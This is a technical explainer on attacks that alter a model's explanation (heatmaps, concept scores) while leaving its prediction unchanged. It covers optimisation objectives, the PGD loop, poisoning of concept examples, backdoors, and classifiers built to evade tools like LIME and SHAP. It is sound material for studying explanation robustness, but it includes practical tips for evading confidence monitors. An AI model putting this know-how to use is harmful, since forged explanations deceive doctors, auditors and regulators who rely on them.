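# Adversarial attacks that change a model's explanation and leave its prediction alone

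## What is an attack on an explanation?

An attack on an explanation is a small, deliberate change to data that makes the explanation of a machine-learning model's output misleading while the output itself stays the same. For example, a photograph of a truck still gets the label "trailer truck", but the heatmap highlights a cloud above the truck instead of the truck itself. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) produced this effect in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, and Baniecki and Biecek (2023) credit them with the first attack of this kind in their survey, *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*. Most later research has used images, but *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (2026) reports the same result for detectors of faked speech.

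### Classifiers, gradients and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and computes a score for every class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". Its prediction is the class with the highest score. A neural network computes these scores through many layers, and the numbers each layer produces are its activations. Anyone who has the network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can also compute the gradient of a score, which gives, for each pixel, how steeply the score rises or falls as that pixel gets slightly brighter.

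An ordinary adversarial example is an image altered so that a classifier gets it wrong, although it looks the same to a person. An attacker can make one using the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to lower the score of the correct class. Each change is small, but a photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, and together the changes lower the score until another class scores higher. Christian Szegedy and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2013. According to *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), medical classifiers remain partly vulnerable even after adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacked images.

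An attack on an explanation uses the same methods as an attack on a prediction. The attacker follows the gradient of the explanation to find a change to the input that alters the explanation, and tries to keep the predicted class the same.

### Two explanations of a zebra

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output that a separate method produces afterwards, without changing the model. Many such methods exist, but two simple ones are enough to show what an attacker can exploit.

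The first is an attribution map, which scores each input feature by how much it mattered. The simplest map is the gradient of the zebra score, with the signs ignored and each value divided by the total so that the values over all pixels sum to one. The brightest pixels are those where a slight change would move the score most. Ghorbani and colleagues divide by the total because otherwise making the whole map fainter or stronger would count as a large change, even if the ranking of the pixels stayed the same.

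A heatmap over the animal's flank shows where the classifier is sensitive, but not whether the stripes, the colour or the outline made the difference. Concept-based explanations are meant to show that. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) start with photographs that the user supplies, some of striped things and some random. They run both sets through the network, record the activations in one layer, and find the direction in those activations that separates striped from random. This direction is the concept activation vector (CAV). Then they check, for each zebra photograph, whether moving its activations slightly in the striped direction would raise the zebra score. The explanation is the share of zebra photographs for which it would.

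Kim and colleagues found that stripes mattered for zebras, and *FastCAV* (2025), which computes the direction with less computation, found the same. Unlike the heatmap, this explanation covers a whole class rather than one picture, and it requires a set of example images that somebody had to collect.

### The general problem

Ghorbani and colleagues state the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. In a slightly more general form than theirs, let $x$ be the input, $\delta$ the change that the attacker adds to it, $E(x)$ the explanation, $c(x)$ the predicted class, and $R$ a reference, meaning whatever the explanation ought to resemble. With $d$ as some measure of distance, the attacker looks for

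$$\max_{\delta}\; d\big(E(x+\delta),\,R\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad c(x+\delta)=c(x).$$

The attacker maximises the explanation error. The first condition keeps every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value so that people do not notice the change. This limit is called the perturbation budget. Attackers usually solve the problem approximately by projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and moves back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it.

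An untargeted attack aims for any large error in the explanation. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a false explanation in advance, such as a heatmap over the cloud, and minimises the distance between it and the model's explanation.

The second condition requires only that the winning class stay the same. An attack could therefore cut the classifier's confidence from 95% to 51% and still qualify, though anyone who watches the confidence would notice. Baniecki and Biecek use a stricter condition, that the outputs be approximately equal, and some recent attacks meet it. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked the heatmaps of CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They tested three CLIP models on each of three image collections and reported changes in predicted probability of at most 0.004.

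### Error compared with what?

The formula leaves the reference open, and researchers have filled the gap in three ways.

Ghorbani and colleagues use the original explanation, so that $R=E(x)$. This choice takes the least work, since it needs no human labels and works for any explanation method. It measures only how much the explanation changes, so an attack that improved a poor original map would still count as a success.

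Another option is annotated truth, where a person who knows the subject marks what the explanation should contain. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, base their whole classification of attacks on comparing the model's explanation with the one a human expert would give. This comparison is closer to what a user cares about, but the error is rarely zero even without an attack. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, compared radiologists with Grad-CAM, a widely used method that draws a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network. The radiologists located findings with a hit rate of 0.888, while Grad-CAM reached 0.575 at best. Anyone who measures an attack against annotations has to separate its effect from a baseline error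 of that size.

The remaining choice is the model's own output. The question is then faithfulness, or how well the explanation reflects what the model computes. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) makes this precise with a surrogate, a function $s$ that approximates the model's output from the explanation alone. If $F(x)$ is the model's scores and $E(x)$ is the explanation, the error on one input is $d\big(F(x),\,s(E(x))\big)$, and an explanation is completely faithful if this error is zero for every input. Kumar and Ahuja require a simple surrogate, in their case a linear one, because it stands in for the reasoning a human reader would have to do. A complicated surrogate might recover the right output from an explanation that no person could use. They built the measure to compare explanation methods, but an attacker could also try to maximise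 the error. The measure suits concept-based explanations better than attribution maps, since many attribution methods have no rule for recovering the output from the map.

These references can give different errors for the same attack, so a figure for "explanation error" means little unless the reference is known. Suppose a classifier has learnt to recognise pneumonia by a metal marker that one hospital leaves in the corner of its X-rays, and the attribution map correctly marks the corner. An attacker moves the map onto the inflamed lung. The error against the original explanation is large. The error against a radiologist's annotation shrinks, because the radiologist would have marked the lung too. The error against the model's output depends on the surrogate. A surrogate that only adds up the contributions of all pixels could return the same total as before and show no error, even though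 the prediction still depends on the marker.

### What the attacker controls

The most direct way to attack an explanation is to change the input. Anyone who uploads the scan, photograph or recording, or can alter it before it reaches the model, can add $\delta$. What else the attacker needs depends on the attack. Ghorbani and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, who knows the weights and can compute any gradient. Babadi and Karimipour call their attacker "grey-box" and write that the attack needs no access to the model's parameters. But their algorithm uses a gradient computed through the model at every step, which they justify by saying that CLIP's weights are public, so the attack seems close to white-box in practice.

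A black-box attacker has no access to the model's weights. *eXIAA* (Pesce and Wei, 2025) assumes an attacker who sees only a model's predictions and explanations, and who alters the image in a single step. Against two standard photo classifiers, this attack produced very different explanations without changing the predicted probabilities. Keeping the weights secret is therefore not enough protection, although this attacker needs to see the explanations, which an operator could withhold from outsiders.

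Changing a model's explanation can do harm even if the prediction stays the same. Vadillo and colleagues give the example of a bank's model that correctly rejects a loan application. A false explanation could lead the applicant to fix the wrong deficiency, or it could attribute the rejection to the applicant's race and make a model that never used race look discriminatory.

Concept-based explanations can also be attacked through the example images that define a concept. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2021) describes an attack that slightly perturbs the photographs defining "striped", which makes stripes appear much less important for recognising zebras than they are. A targeted version makes corgis look important for recognising honeycombs. The attacker changes neither the model nor the zebra photographs, so the predictions on the zebras cannot change,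 and the second condition of the optimisation problem holds automatically.

Brown and Kvinge call the example images a single point of failure. People collect a set once and reuse it many times, so a few altered files can distort every later explanation that uses the set. The sets are also small. Brown and Kvinge used 40 images per concept from a public texture collection, and Kim and colleagues had used as few as 30 from a search engine. An attacker might need only a way to get pictures into a source that analysts trust and a copy of the model or a roughly similar one.

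An attacker who controls the training data is in a stronger position, because they can shape the model before anyone explains it. Baniecki and Biecek describe backdoors, which attackers most often plant by poisoning training data. The trained model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger pattern, such as a sticker, and then its explanation changes drastically.

The strongest attacker controls the model itself, and is probably its developer. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (presented in 2019), Heo, Joo and Moon retrained image classifiers so that their heatmaps pointed to the wrong places, which lowered their accuracy by about two percentage points. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) disguised a classifier that decided purely by race. LIME and SHAP are two popular attribution methods that feed a model altered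 inputs and measure how its output changes. Slack and colleagues trained a detector for these inputs and sent the ones it flagged to a second, harmless classifier, so the explanations looked innocent while real people still got the racist decision.

Manipulating a model and perturbing an input differ in how many images they affect and whom they deceive. Heo and colleagues changed the function that computes the prediction, and false heatmaps then appeared across the entire validation set, on images that nobody had altered. Perturbing an input leaves the function unchanged, and the attacker normally has to compute a new $\delta$ for each image. A developer who manipulates a model deceives regulators and customers, whereas someone who perturbs an input may be deceiving the developer too.

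### Attacks that also change the prediction

Some related attacks change the predicted class. Ordinary adversarial examples do this and ignore the explanation, while other attacks also produce an explanation that supports the new class. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) gives the example of a healthy chest X-ray that receives the label "pneumonia" and a supporting heatmap. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues changed an electrocardiogram's label from normal to abnormal while keeping the explanation concentrated on a plausible stretch of the signal that they had chosen beforehand. If we exclude these attacks and those that manipulate the model, the remaining attacks perturb only the input or the concept examples and leave the model and its predicted class unchanged.

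### The medical case

The usual example of harm is medical. Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a classifier that labels a pathology image malignant and a heatmap that marks one section of the tissue, which a doctor may use to choose where to take a biopsy. An attacked copy of the image looks the same and is still labeled malignant, but the heatmap marks a different section, so the doctor may take the biopsy from there instead. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* gives a similar example in which a chest X-ray shows pneumonia in the left lung and is labeled correctly, but the heatmap highlights the right lung. Babadi and Karimipour add that standard monitoring tracks predictions, so it would not detect such an attack.

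All of these are thought experiments, and Babadi and Karimipour tested their attack on everyday photographs rather than X-rays. A radiologist can also look at the lungs directly. Vadillo and colleagues argue that an expert will notice a plainly wrong explanation, so the attacker has to aim for an ambiguous one. If they are right, the swapped lung would more often waste time and reduce trust than lead to the wrong treatment. They see more danger where the explanation matters more than the label, for instance when doctors choose a treatment based on why a model rates a patient as high-risk.

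People without expertise are easier to mislead. Baniecki and Biecek cite a user study by Schneider and colleagues in which 140 crowdworkers made 3,500 judgements about whether a model had classified film reviews correctly. The researchers had manipulated some of the explanations, and these misled many participants.

The damage also depends on how much a hospital relies on heatmaps. Chapagai and colleagues examined 303,768 decisions from each of two chest X-ray models to test whether heatmaps help catch the models' mistakes. They started with an error detector that used only the model's confidence, then added a measure of how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the relevant part of the chest. This never raised the detector's area under the curve, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, by more than 0.011. They advise hospitals to monitor confidence instead. A forged heatmap would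 do less harm in a hospital that does so than in one that relies on heatmaps to catch errors.

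## What does the attacker try to maximise?

The optimisation problem does not specify the distance $d$, so the attacker must first choose one. This choice determines whether a heatmap scatters, shifts to one side or turns into a picture that the attacker picked. The options are limited because a gradient is only useful for quantities that change smoothly with the pixels, and many of the scores that researchers report do not.

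### Shifting importance within the map

Let $x'=x+\delta$ be the attacked input and $E_i(x')$ the importance of pixel $i$ in its attribution map. Ghorbani and colleagues tried three objectives:

$$D_{\text{top-}k}=-\sum_{i\in B}E_i(x'),\qquad D_{\text{centre}}=\lVert C(x')-C(x)\rVert_2,\qquad D_{\text{region}}=\sum_{i\in A}E_i(x').$$

Here $B$ is the set of the $k$ pixels that scored highest before the attack, $C$ is the map's centre of mass (the average pixel position, weighted by importance), and $A$ is a region the attacker picks. The values of a map sum to one, so any importance removed from $B$ moves to other pixels.

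The top-$k$ objective reduces the importance of the $k$ features that originally ranked highest, without specifying where that importance should go. It suits an attacker who only wants to hide the real evidence, and it works for any kind of data, including tabular data such as loan applications. It is weaker on images because importance can move to neighbouring pixels, which improves the objective but leaves a bright patch in the same place on the heatmap.

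The mass-centre objective avoids this by rewarding how far the map's centre of mass moves. It is the better choice for misleading someone who glances at a heatmap, but it needs data with a spatial layout. It also does not reward changes that leave the centre in place, even if the map looks completely different, as when importance spreads evenly outwards from the middle into a ring.

The target-region objective is for an attacker who wants the explanation to highlight a specific wrong part of the image, such as the cloud above the truck. Ghorbani and colleagues outlined the cloud using a program that divides a photograph into patches of similar pixels. They reported no average results for this attack because someone has to choose a sensible region for every image.

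### Copying a whole map

An attacker can also specify every pixel of the false explanation. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, minimise

$$\lVert E(x')-R\rVert^2+\gamma\,\lVert F(x')-F(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $R$ is the target map and $F$ is the model's vector of outputs for all classes. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target. The second penalises any change in the outputs, and the constant $\gamma$ sets how much that matters relative to the first. In their experiments $R$ was usually the map of another, randomly chosen photograph, so that a picture of a dog received the explanation of a cat. In one demonstration the heatmap spelled out a sentence announcing that somebody had manipulated it.

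This loss is the right choice for showing that an explanation can be made to look like nearly anything. It is also right for an attacker who needs the forged map to look natural, since a map taken from a real photograph has the texture of a real map. Its drawback is that squared distance counts all pixels equally, so an attacker who only wants the map to highlight the cloud would put much of the effort into background pixels that nobody will look at.

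With CLIP, the target can be a word. Its heatmaps show how similar each patch of the image is to a piece of text, and Babadi and Karimipour minimise

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i\in T}s_i+\frac{\alpha}{P-K}\sum_{i\notin T}s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the similarity between patch $i$ and the target word, $T$ holds the $K$ most similar of the $P$ patches, and $\alpha$ is a weight. This raises a few patches and suppresses the rest. In their example, CLIP still recognised a bench while the attack steered the heatmap towards "ground". Anyone who wants to reproduce the attack should check the signs, though. The printed algorithm steps in the direction that increases a loss it is meant to decrease, and an additional term meant to sharpen the heatmap would blur it if minimised.

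### Correlation and cosine distances

Squared distance depends on the overall scale of the two maps, which is a nuisance when different explanation methods produce numbers of very different sizes. Two common alternatives remove the scale:

$$D_{\cos}=1-\frac{E(x)\cdot E(x')}{\lVert E(x)\rVert\,\lVert E(x')\rVert},\qquad D_{\text{corr}}=\frac{1-r\big(E(x),E(x')\big)}{2}.$$

The cosine distance depends only on the angle between the maps, treated as vectors. If both vectors have length one, the squared Euclidean distance between them is $2D_{\cos}$. The other formula uses Pearson's correlation coefficient $r$, which is the same cosine after subtracting each map's average, so it is also unchanged by adding a constant to every pixel.

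Both distances appear in work on defences. *FAR* (2020) uses $D_{\text{corr}}$ to train models whose maps stay correlated with the originals throughout a small neighbourhood of each input, and *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) lists an earlier training method that penalises $D_{\cos}$. These methods minimise the same distances that an attacker maximises. Either distance is a reasonable default for an untargeted attack on a whole map, but neither lets the attacker control where the importance goes.

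Before the attack begins, the two maps are identical and these distances are at their minimum, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow. The squared distance from the original map has the same problem, and the gradient of the mass-centre distance is undefined at that point. A small random first step avoids both problems. The top-$k$ and target-region sums have neither problem.

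### Ranks and thresholds need stand-ins

Researchers often judge an attack by whether it reorders the pixels, using rank correlation or top-$k$ intersection (the share of the $k$ most important pixels that stay in the top $k$). An attacker cannot follow the gradient of either measure. Suppose one pixel has importance 0.30 and another 0.28. Raising the lower one to 0.29 doesn't change the ranking, and the two swap only when it passes 0.30. As *Beyond Score Changes* (2024) explains for attacks on image-quality models, a ranking is constant between such swaps, so its derivative is either zero or undefined.

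Thresholds also give the attacker no useful gradient. *Factor Graph-based Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) describes attacks that erase concepts, introduce them or do both at once, and it counts a concept as present when its activation exceeds a cutoff. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) counts an untargeted attack as successful when the distance between the explanations reaches a cutoff. In both cases, the attacker can follow the gradient of the underlying activation or distance and apply the cutoff only at the end to check whether the attack worked.

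Ranks take more thought. Ghorbani and colleagues mention the number of pixels that drop out of the top $k$ as an example of what to maximise, but their algorithm uses the sum $D_{\text{top-}k}$ instead. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, start from pairs of features. If feature $i$ is in the original top $k$ and feature $j$ is not, the pair swaps places when the gap $E_i(x')-E_j(x')$ falls below zero. Whether it has swapped is a yes-or-no question with no useful gradient, but the gap itself is smooth, so their attack minimises the sum of all such gaps:

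$$\sum_{i\in B}\;\sum_{j\notin B}\big(E_i(x')-E_j(x')\big).$$

On a map that sums to one, this objective is equivalent to the top-$k$ objective. If $S$ is the total importance of the top $k$ pixels and there are $n$ pixels, the double sum is $(n-k)S-k(1-S)=nS-k$, which is smallest when $S$ is smallest. The two objectives differ for Chen and colleagues because they use raw gradients, which can be negative and need not sum to a fixed value. They point out that the sum can stop improving before any pair of pixels has swapped order, although in practice minimising it was enough to attack some explanations.

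Another stand-in comes from *SEAT* (2022), a method for stabilising the attention weights a model assigns to its inputs. It sums the absolute differences between two vectors over only the entries in the top $k$ of either. The paper argues that a distance over all entries is too loose because it contains no information about which entries are at the top. "Soft" rankings are another option, and replace the ranking function with a smooth approximation. *Beyond Score Changes* notes that many are slow to compute, but describes an efficient one.

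Correlation and cosine distances can also substitute for rank correlation, which is why *FAR* uses Pearson's correlation. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) gives some theoretical support: when an attacked map has a higher cosine similarity to the original, its expected Kendall correlation (a score based on how many pairs of pixels keep their order) is also higher. Because this result is about expectations, it doesn't guarantee that lowering the cosine similarity of one particular map will reorder its most important pixels.

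### Making the explanation disagree with the model

All the objectives so far compare one explanation with another. An attack on faithfulness would instead compare the explanation with the model, by maximising the surrogate error

$$d\big(F(x'),\,s(E(x'))\big),$$

where $s$ is the surrogate that rebuilds the model's output from the explanation. If the attacker also holds $F(x')$ close to $F(x)$, any large increase has to come from the rebuilt output. The concept scores might come to add up to "horse" while the model still outputs "zebra". This is the natural objective for someone who wants an explanation that is wrong and not merely different. If the model really does rely on other evidence in the attacked image, and the explanation correctly reports that, the surrogate error need not rise at all.

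Kumar and Ahuja measure this gap in two ways for classifiers. One is the average absolute difference between the logits, the raw class scores before the model converts them into probabilities. The other is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 1. They use both because averaging over all classes makes an error on the predicted class look smaller, while errors on classes with low probability barely change the second measure. An attacker who maximised only one of them could leave the other almost unchanged.

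With their linear surrogate, it is possible to work out what such an attack would do. Let $h$ be the activations that enter the model's last layer, and $w_i$ the weights for class $i$, so that the logit is $w_i\cdot h$ (ignoring a constant). Suppose that the score of concept $k$ is the dot product of $h$ with a concept direction $v_{ik}$, and that $a_{ik}$ is the concept's importance for the class. The gap is then

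$$w_i\cdot h-\sum_k a_{ik}\,(v_{ik}\cdot h)=\Big(w_i-\sum_k a_{ik}v_{ik}\Big)\cdot h.$$

The bracket is the part of the class's weights that the concepts fail to capture. The attacker would change the image so that the activations grow along this direction while $w_i\cdot h$ stays the same. If the concepts captured the weights perfectly, the bracket would be zero and no change to the image could produce an error. So this attack exploits flaws that the explanation already had. Such flaws are common in practice. On unaltered photographs of objects, the most faithful of the seven methods that Kumar and Ahuja compared still had a probability error of 0.195. A fair report of an attack would therefore give the increase over the error on unaltered images.

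When concepts are found by non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), their scores are no longer simple dot products, which complicates the algebra. NMF takes a table of activations, one row per image, and approximates each row as a mixture of a few concept vectors, using no negative numbers. It is unclear whether anyone has published an attack that directly maximises surrogate error against such explanations, but some related work suggests which objectives would succeed.

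*LaFA* (Vu, Nebgen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the reconstruction error, the difference between the original table and the one rebuilt from the concepts, is a poor thing to maximise. If the attacker adds noise to the data, the old factorisation still fits the new data to within the old error plus the size of the noise, so the best new factorisation can do no worse. In the paper's experiment, the reconstruction error rose by barely more than the added noise.

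The attack worked when it maximised the feature error, the distance between the extracted features and the true ones. NMF returns its features in arbitrary order, so the formula first pairs them with the true features in whichever way gives the smallest distance. On a synthetic table with three known features, changing the data by about 3% distorted the features by 40%, while the reconstruction error still looked harmless. However, Vu and colleagues attacked NMF without a classifier, and they reran the factorisation on the altered data. This resembles tampering with the images that an analyst extracts concepts from more than perturbing a single image afterwards.

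Surrogate error can be large even when the reconstruction error is small. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the classifier's last layer, which multiplies any small difference between the real and rebuilt activations by its weights. If the weights are large, the output changes a lot. In one test, a model that had classified every image correctly got only 40% right for the class "train" when it received activations rebuilt by CRAFT, an established NMF method. *FACE* therefore adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two output distributions to the objective that the factorisation minimises. An attacker could try to maximise this divergence. *FACE* guarantees that the outputs stay close if the divergence is small, but that would not help here, because nothing keeps the divergence small on an attacked image that was not used in the fitting.

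*Attack logics, not outputs* (2025) presents an attack, ConPAtt, designed to violate a property that involves both concepts and outputs, such as "anything labelled a zebra has stripes". A violation doesn't necessarily make the explanation wrong, since the network may really have stopped detecting stripes, so the attack's objective is not surrogate error. The paper criticises earlier attacks for treating concepts in isolation from the prediction. A later paper with the same main title, *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026), says the relationship between the two has still received little attention.

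For attribution maps, the closest equivalent is infidelity, which *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduced and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) analyses alongside other measures. The map cannot rebuild the output, but it can predict how the output will change. If $f$ is the score of the predicted class and $u$ is a random change to subtract from the input, the infidelity at the attacked image is

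$$\mathbb{E}_u\Big[\big(E(x')\cdot u-[f(x')-f(x'-u)]\big)^2\Big].$$

This needs a map with its signs and scale intact, and substantial changes $u$. A plain gradient by definition predicts the effect of tiny changes almost perfectly, so the attacker would have almost nothing to maximise if $u$ were tiny.

### Holding the prediction fixed

Requiring that the class stay the same is another threshold. The condition either holds or fails, so the attacker can't use it to tell when the image is getting close to the border with another class. One option is to impose it as a hard check, for example by testing the class after every step and rejecting any step that changes it. This guarantees that the label stays the same, but the model's confidence in it can still fall.

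Ghorbani and colleagues run the attack without regard to the class, keep every intermediate image, and return the one whose explanation changed most among those that still have the original label. This method is even simpler, because it adds no term to the objective and no constant to tune. It could fail if the attack crossed into another class early and stayed there, because only the first few images, whose explanations had changed little, would qualify. That does not seem to have happened often, since all of their images kept the original label and the confidence did not change significantly.

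The penalty that Dombrowski and colleagues use covers all the outputs, so it helps preserve the confidence and the runner-up classes as well as the label. It is also smooth, so its gradient can counteract changes in the outputs before the class changes. In their tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, every image kept its class, and the median change in the output vector was around 0.001. If the penalty's weight, $\gamma$, is too small, the outputs drift, and if it is too large, the explanation hardly changes. The penalty doesn't guarantee that the class stays the same, so a careful attacker would still check it at the end.

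Babadi and Karimipour use a slightly different penalty, the negative logarithm of the original label's probability. It is lowest when the model is completely certain of that label, so it pushes confidence up rather than keeping it at its original level. The penalty on all outputs is better for an attacker worried about a monitor that tracks confidence.

### When the objective differs from the reported score

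An attack that maximises one quantity can look weak when somebody measures another. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a small example from ordinary attacks on predictions. A classifier has the three scores $(-x_2,\,-x_1,\,x_1)$, and the input $(0,-1)$ belongs to the first class. The attacker may move the point by a distance of 0.8. Maximising the usual training loss moves it to $(0,-0.2)$, where the first class still wins with a score of 0.2 against 0 and 0. Maximising the lead of a wrong class over the right one moves the point diagonally, to about $(0.57,-0.43)$, where the third class wins. The failed attack has the higher training loss because it leaves the correct class with a slightly lower probability (0.38 against 0.40).

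Chen and colleagues showed the same problem for explanations. They attacked undefended models in two ways, by minimising the sum of gaps and by maximising the squared distance between the maps. They then counted how many of the top features stayed at the top, using the top 8 for tables of personal data (Adult, Bank and COMPAS) and the top 50 for images and graphs.

| Dataset | Top features kept after the gap attack | Top features kept after the squared-distance attack |
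|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.6% | 87.7% |
| Bank | 83.0% | 94.0% |
| COMPAS | 84.2% | 99.7% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 59.0% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 66.5% | 68.3% |
| ADHD (graphs) | 45.5% | 81.1% |
| BP (graphs) | 69.4% | 88.9% |

On COMPAS, explanations look practically immune when the attacker maximises squared distance. On Adult and CIFAR-10, the choice of what to maximise hardly matters, so its effect depends on the data and the model. The choice can matter because squared distance can grow without changing the order of the top features. In one image example, the map closer to the original shared only 36% of its top 50 pixels, while a map further away shared 92%.

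The mismatch can even change whether a defence appears to help. Chen and colleagues also tested a model that they had trained on attacked inputs. On Adult, it kept 91.4% of its top features under the squared-distance attack, compared with 87.7% for the undefended model. Under the gap attack, it kept only 68.4%, while the undefended model kept 87.6%.

Reported scores can also understate the damage an attack causes. When Ghorbani and colleagues compared their top-$k$ and mass-centre attacks on 512 photographs, the two scored about equally on rank correlation and top-1000 intersection, but the mass-centre attack changed the heatmaps more visibly. The distance the heatmap's centre of mass moved tracked the visible change better than either score.

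## How is the perturbation computed, and within what limits?

Most published attacks use nearly the same short loop to search for a perturbation that maximises the attacker's chosen objective. They differ in how much change they allow, how many steps they take and how big each step is. These settings matter because a badly tuned attack fails, and its failure can be mistaken for evidence that the explanation is robust.

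### The loop, line by line

Let $D$ be the objective, $\alpha$ the step size and $x^0$ the starting image. In the attack that Ghorbani and colleagues describe, step number $p$ is

$$x^{p}=\operatorname{clip}\Big(x^{p-1}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x D(x^{p-1})\big)\Big).$$

This is PGD with signed steps.

Ghorbani and colleagues start from the original image, but an attack can also start from a random point inside the budget. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (Singh, Kumari and colleagues, 2019) adds a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to every pixel before the first step, when generating attacked images to train classifiers whose maps resist manipulation. This takes almost no computation, and it lets the attack proceed when the objective has no usable gradient at the original image.

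The attacker then computes the gradient $\nabla_x D$ but keeps only its signs, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by exactly $\alpha$. This is the best small step when the limit applies to each pixel separately. For a small change $\delta$, the objective rises by about $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel $i$. If no $|\delta_i|$ may exceed $\alpha$, the sum is largest when every pixel moves the full $\alpha$ in the direction given by the sign of $g_i$. Moving a pixel with a weak gradient adds little to the sum, but it doesn't reduce how far any other pixel can move.

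The attacker then clips any pixel that has moved too far from its original brightness. With a budget of 8, a pixel that started at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, so if a step takes it to 108.5, the attacker sets it back to 108. The attacker must measure this distance from the original image. The formula in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026), a paper on training classifiers against attacks, uses the current image instead. An attacker who followed it literally would have no limit on the total change, because the image could drift a little further with every step.

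A second clip keeps pixel values within the valid range for an image. A pixel at 250 could reach 258 under the budget, but the maximum is 255. Babadi and Karimipour apply this clip after every step, as do Dombrowski and colleagues. The attack in *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025), which targets the internal representations of models that read images and text, applies it once at the end. Either way, the clip cannot break the budget, because it only moves pixels back towards their original values. Ordinary image files store pixel values as whole numbers, so an attacker who has to upload a file should round the values and check that the attack still works.

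Finally, the attacker chooses which image to keep. An earlier image may be better than the last one, because fixed-size steps tend to overshoot a peak and then move back and forth around it. This is another reason for Ghorbani and colleagues' rule of keeping the image with the highest $D$ among those the model still assigns to the original class. Babadi and Karimipour return the last image.

To choose an image, the attacker only has to compare scores, so the score used here does not need a gradient. Singh and colleagues test their classifiers with the top-$k$ version of the loop and list Kendall's rank correlation as its measure of dissimilarity. They presumably followed the gradient of the top-$k$ sum and used the correlation only to pick the best image.

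### A two-feature example

Suppose a model has two input features, outputs $f=x_1x_2$, and assigns the class "yes" whenever $f$ exceeds 0.5. At the input $(1.0,\,0.9)$, the gradient is $x_2=0.9$ with respect to $x_1$ and $x_1=1.0$ with respect to $x_2$. Dividing both by their total of 1.9 gives an importance of 0.474 for feature 1 and 0.526 for feature 2, so the explanation ranks feature 2 first.

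The attacker wants to push feature 2 out of first place, with a budget of $\epsilon=0.1$ and a step size of $\alpha=0.05$. This is the top-$k$ objective with $k=1$:

$$D=-\frac{x_1}{x_1+x_2},\qquad \nabla D=\frac{(-x_2,\;x_1)}{(x_1+x_2)^2}.$$

At the starting point, the gradient of $D$ is about $(-0.249,\,0.277)$. The first component is negative and the second is positive, so the attacker lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$ by 0.05 each, arriving at $(0.95,\,0.95)$. The gradient there is $(-0.263,\,0.263)$. The signs haven't changed, so the next step leads to $(0.90,\,1.00)$.

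| Steps taken | Input | Output | Importance of feature 1 | Importance of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 0.90) | 0.9000 | 0.474 | 0.526 |
| 1 | (0.95, 0.95) | 0.9025 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | (0.90, 1.00) | 0.9000 | 0.526 | 0.474 |

After two steps, the ranking has flipped and the output is back at exactly 0.90. A third step would lead to $(0.85,\,1.05)$, but both features have already changed by the full budget, so clipping returns the input to $(0.90,\,1.00)$. The attacker keeps this input because it has the highest $D$ of the three and still belongs to the class "yes". No attack within this budget could reach a higher $D$, because $D$ depends only on the ratio of $x_1$ to $x_2$, which is smallest at this corner of the allowed region.

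The attack works because the slope for each feature depends on the value of the other. The linear model $f=0.9x_1+x_2$ would have the same explanation at the original input, but its gradient is $(0.9,\,1.0)$ at every other input too. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that no perturbation can change the gradient map of a linear model. Deep networks are far from linear, and the geometry of their outputs explains much of why these attacks succeed.

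### Why the attack needs second derivatives

A gradient map consists of first derivatives, so an attacker who wants to know how the map will change needs second derivatives. If the map is $g(x)=\nabla S(x)$ for a class score $S$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x D = H\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial g},$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the score. In the two-feature example, $H$ has zeros on its diagonal and ones elsewhere, so multiplying by it swaps the two entries of a vector. The attacker wants to shrink the slope for feature 2, and the swap shows that the way to do that is to lower feature 1.

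For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the Hessian $H$ has about 23 billion entries, but the formula uses only the product of $H$ with one vector. Standard software computes this product by differentiating through the gradient calculation, which takes a few times as much computation as one gradient.

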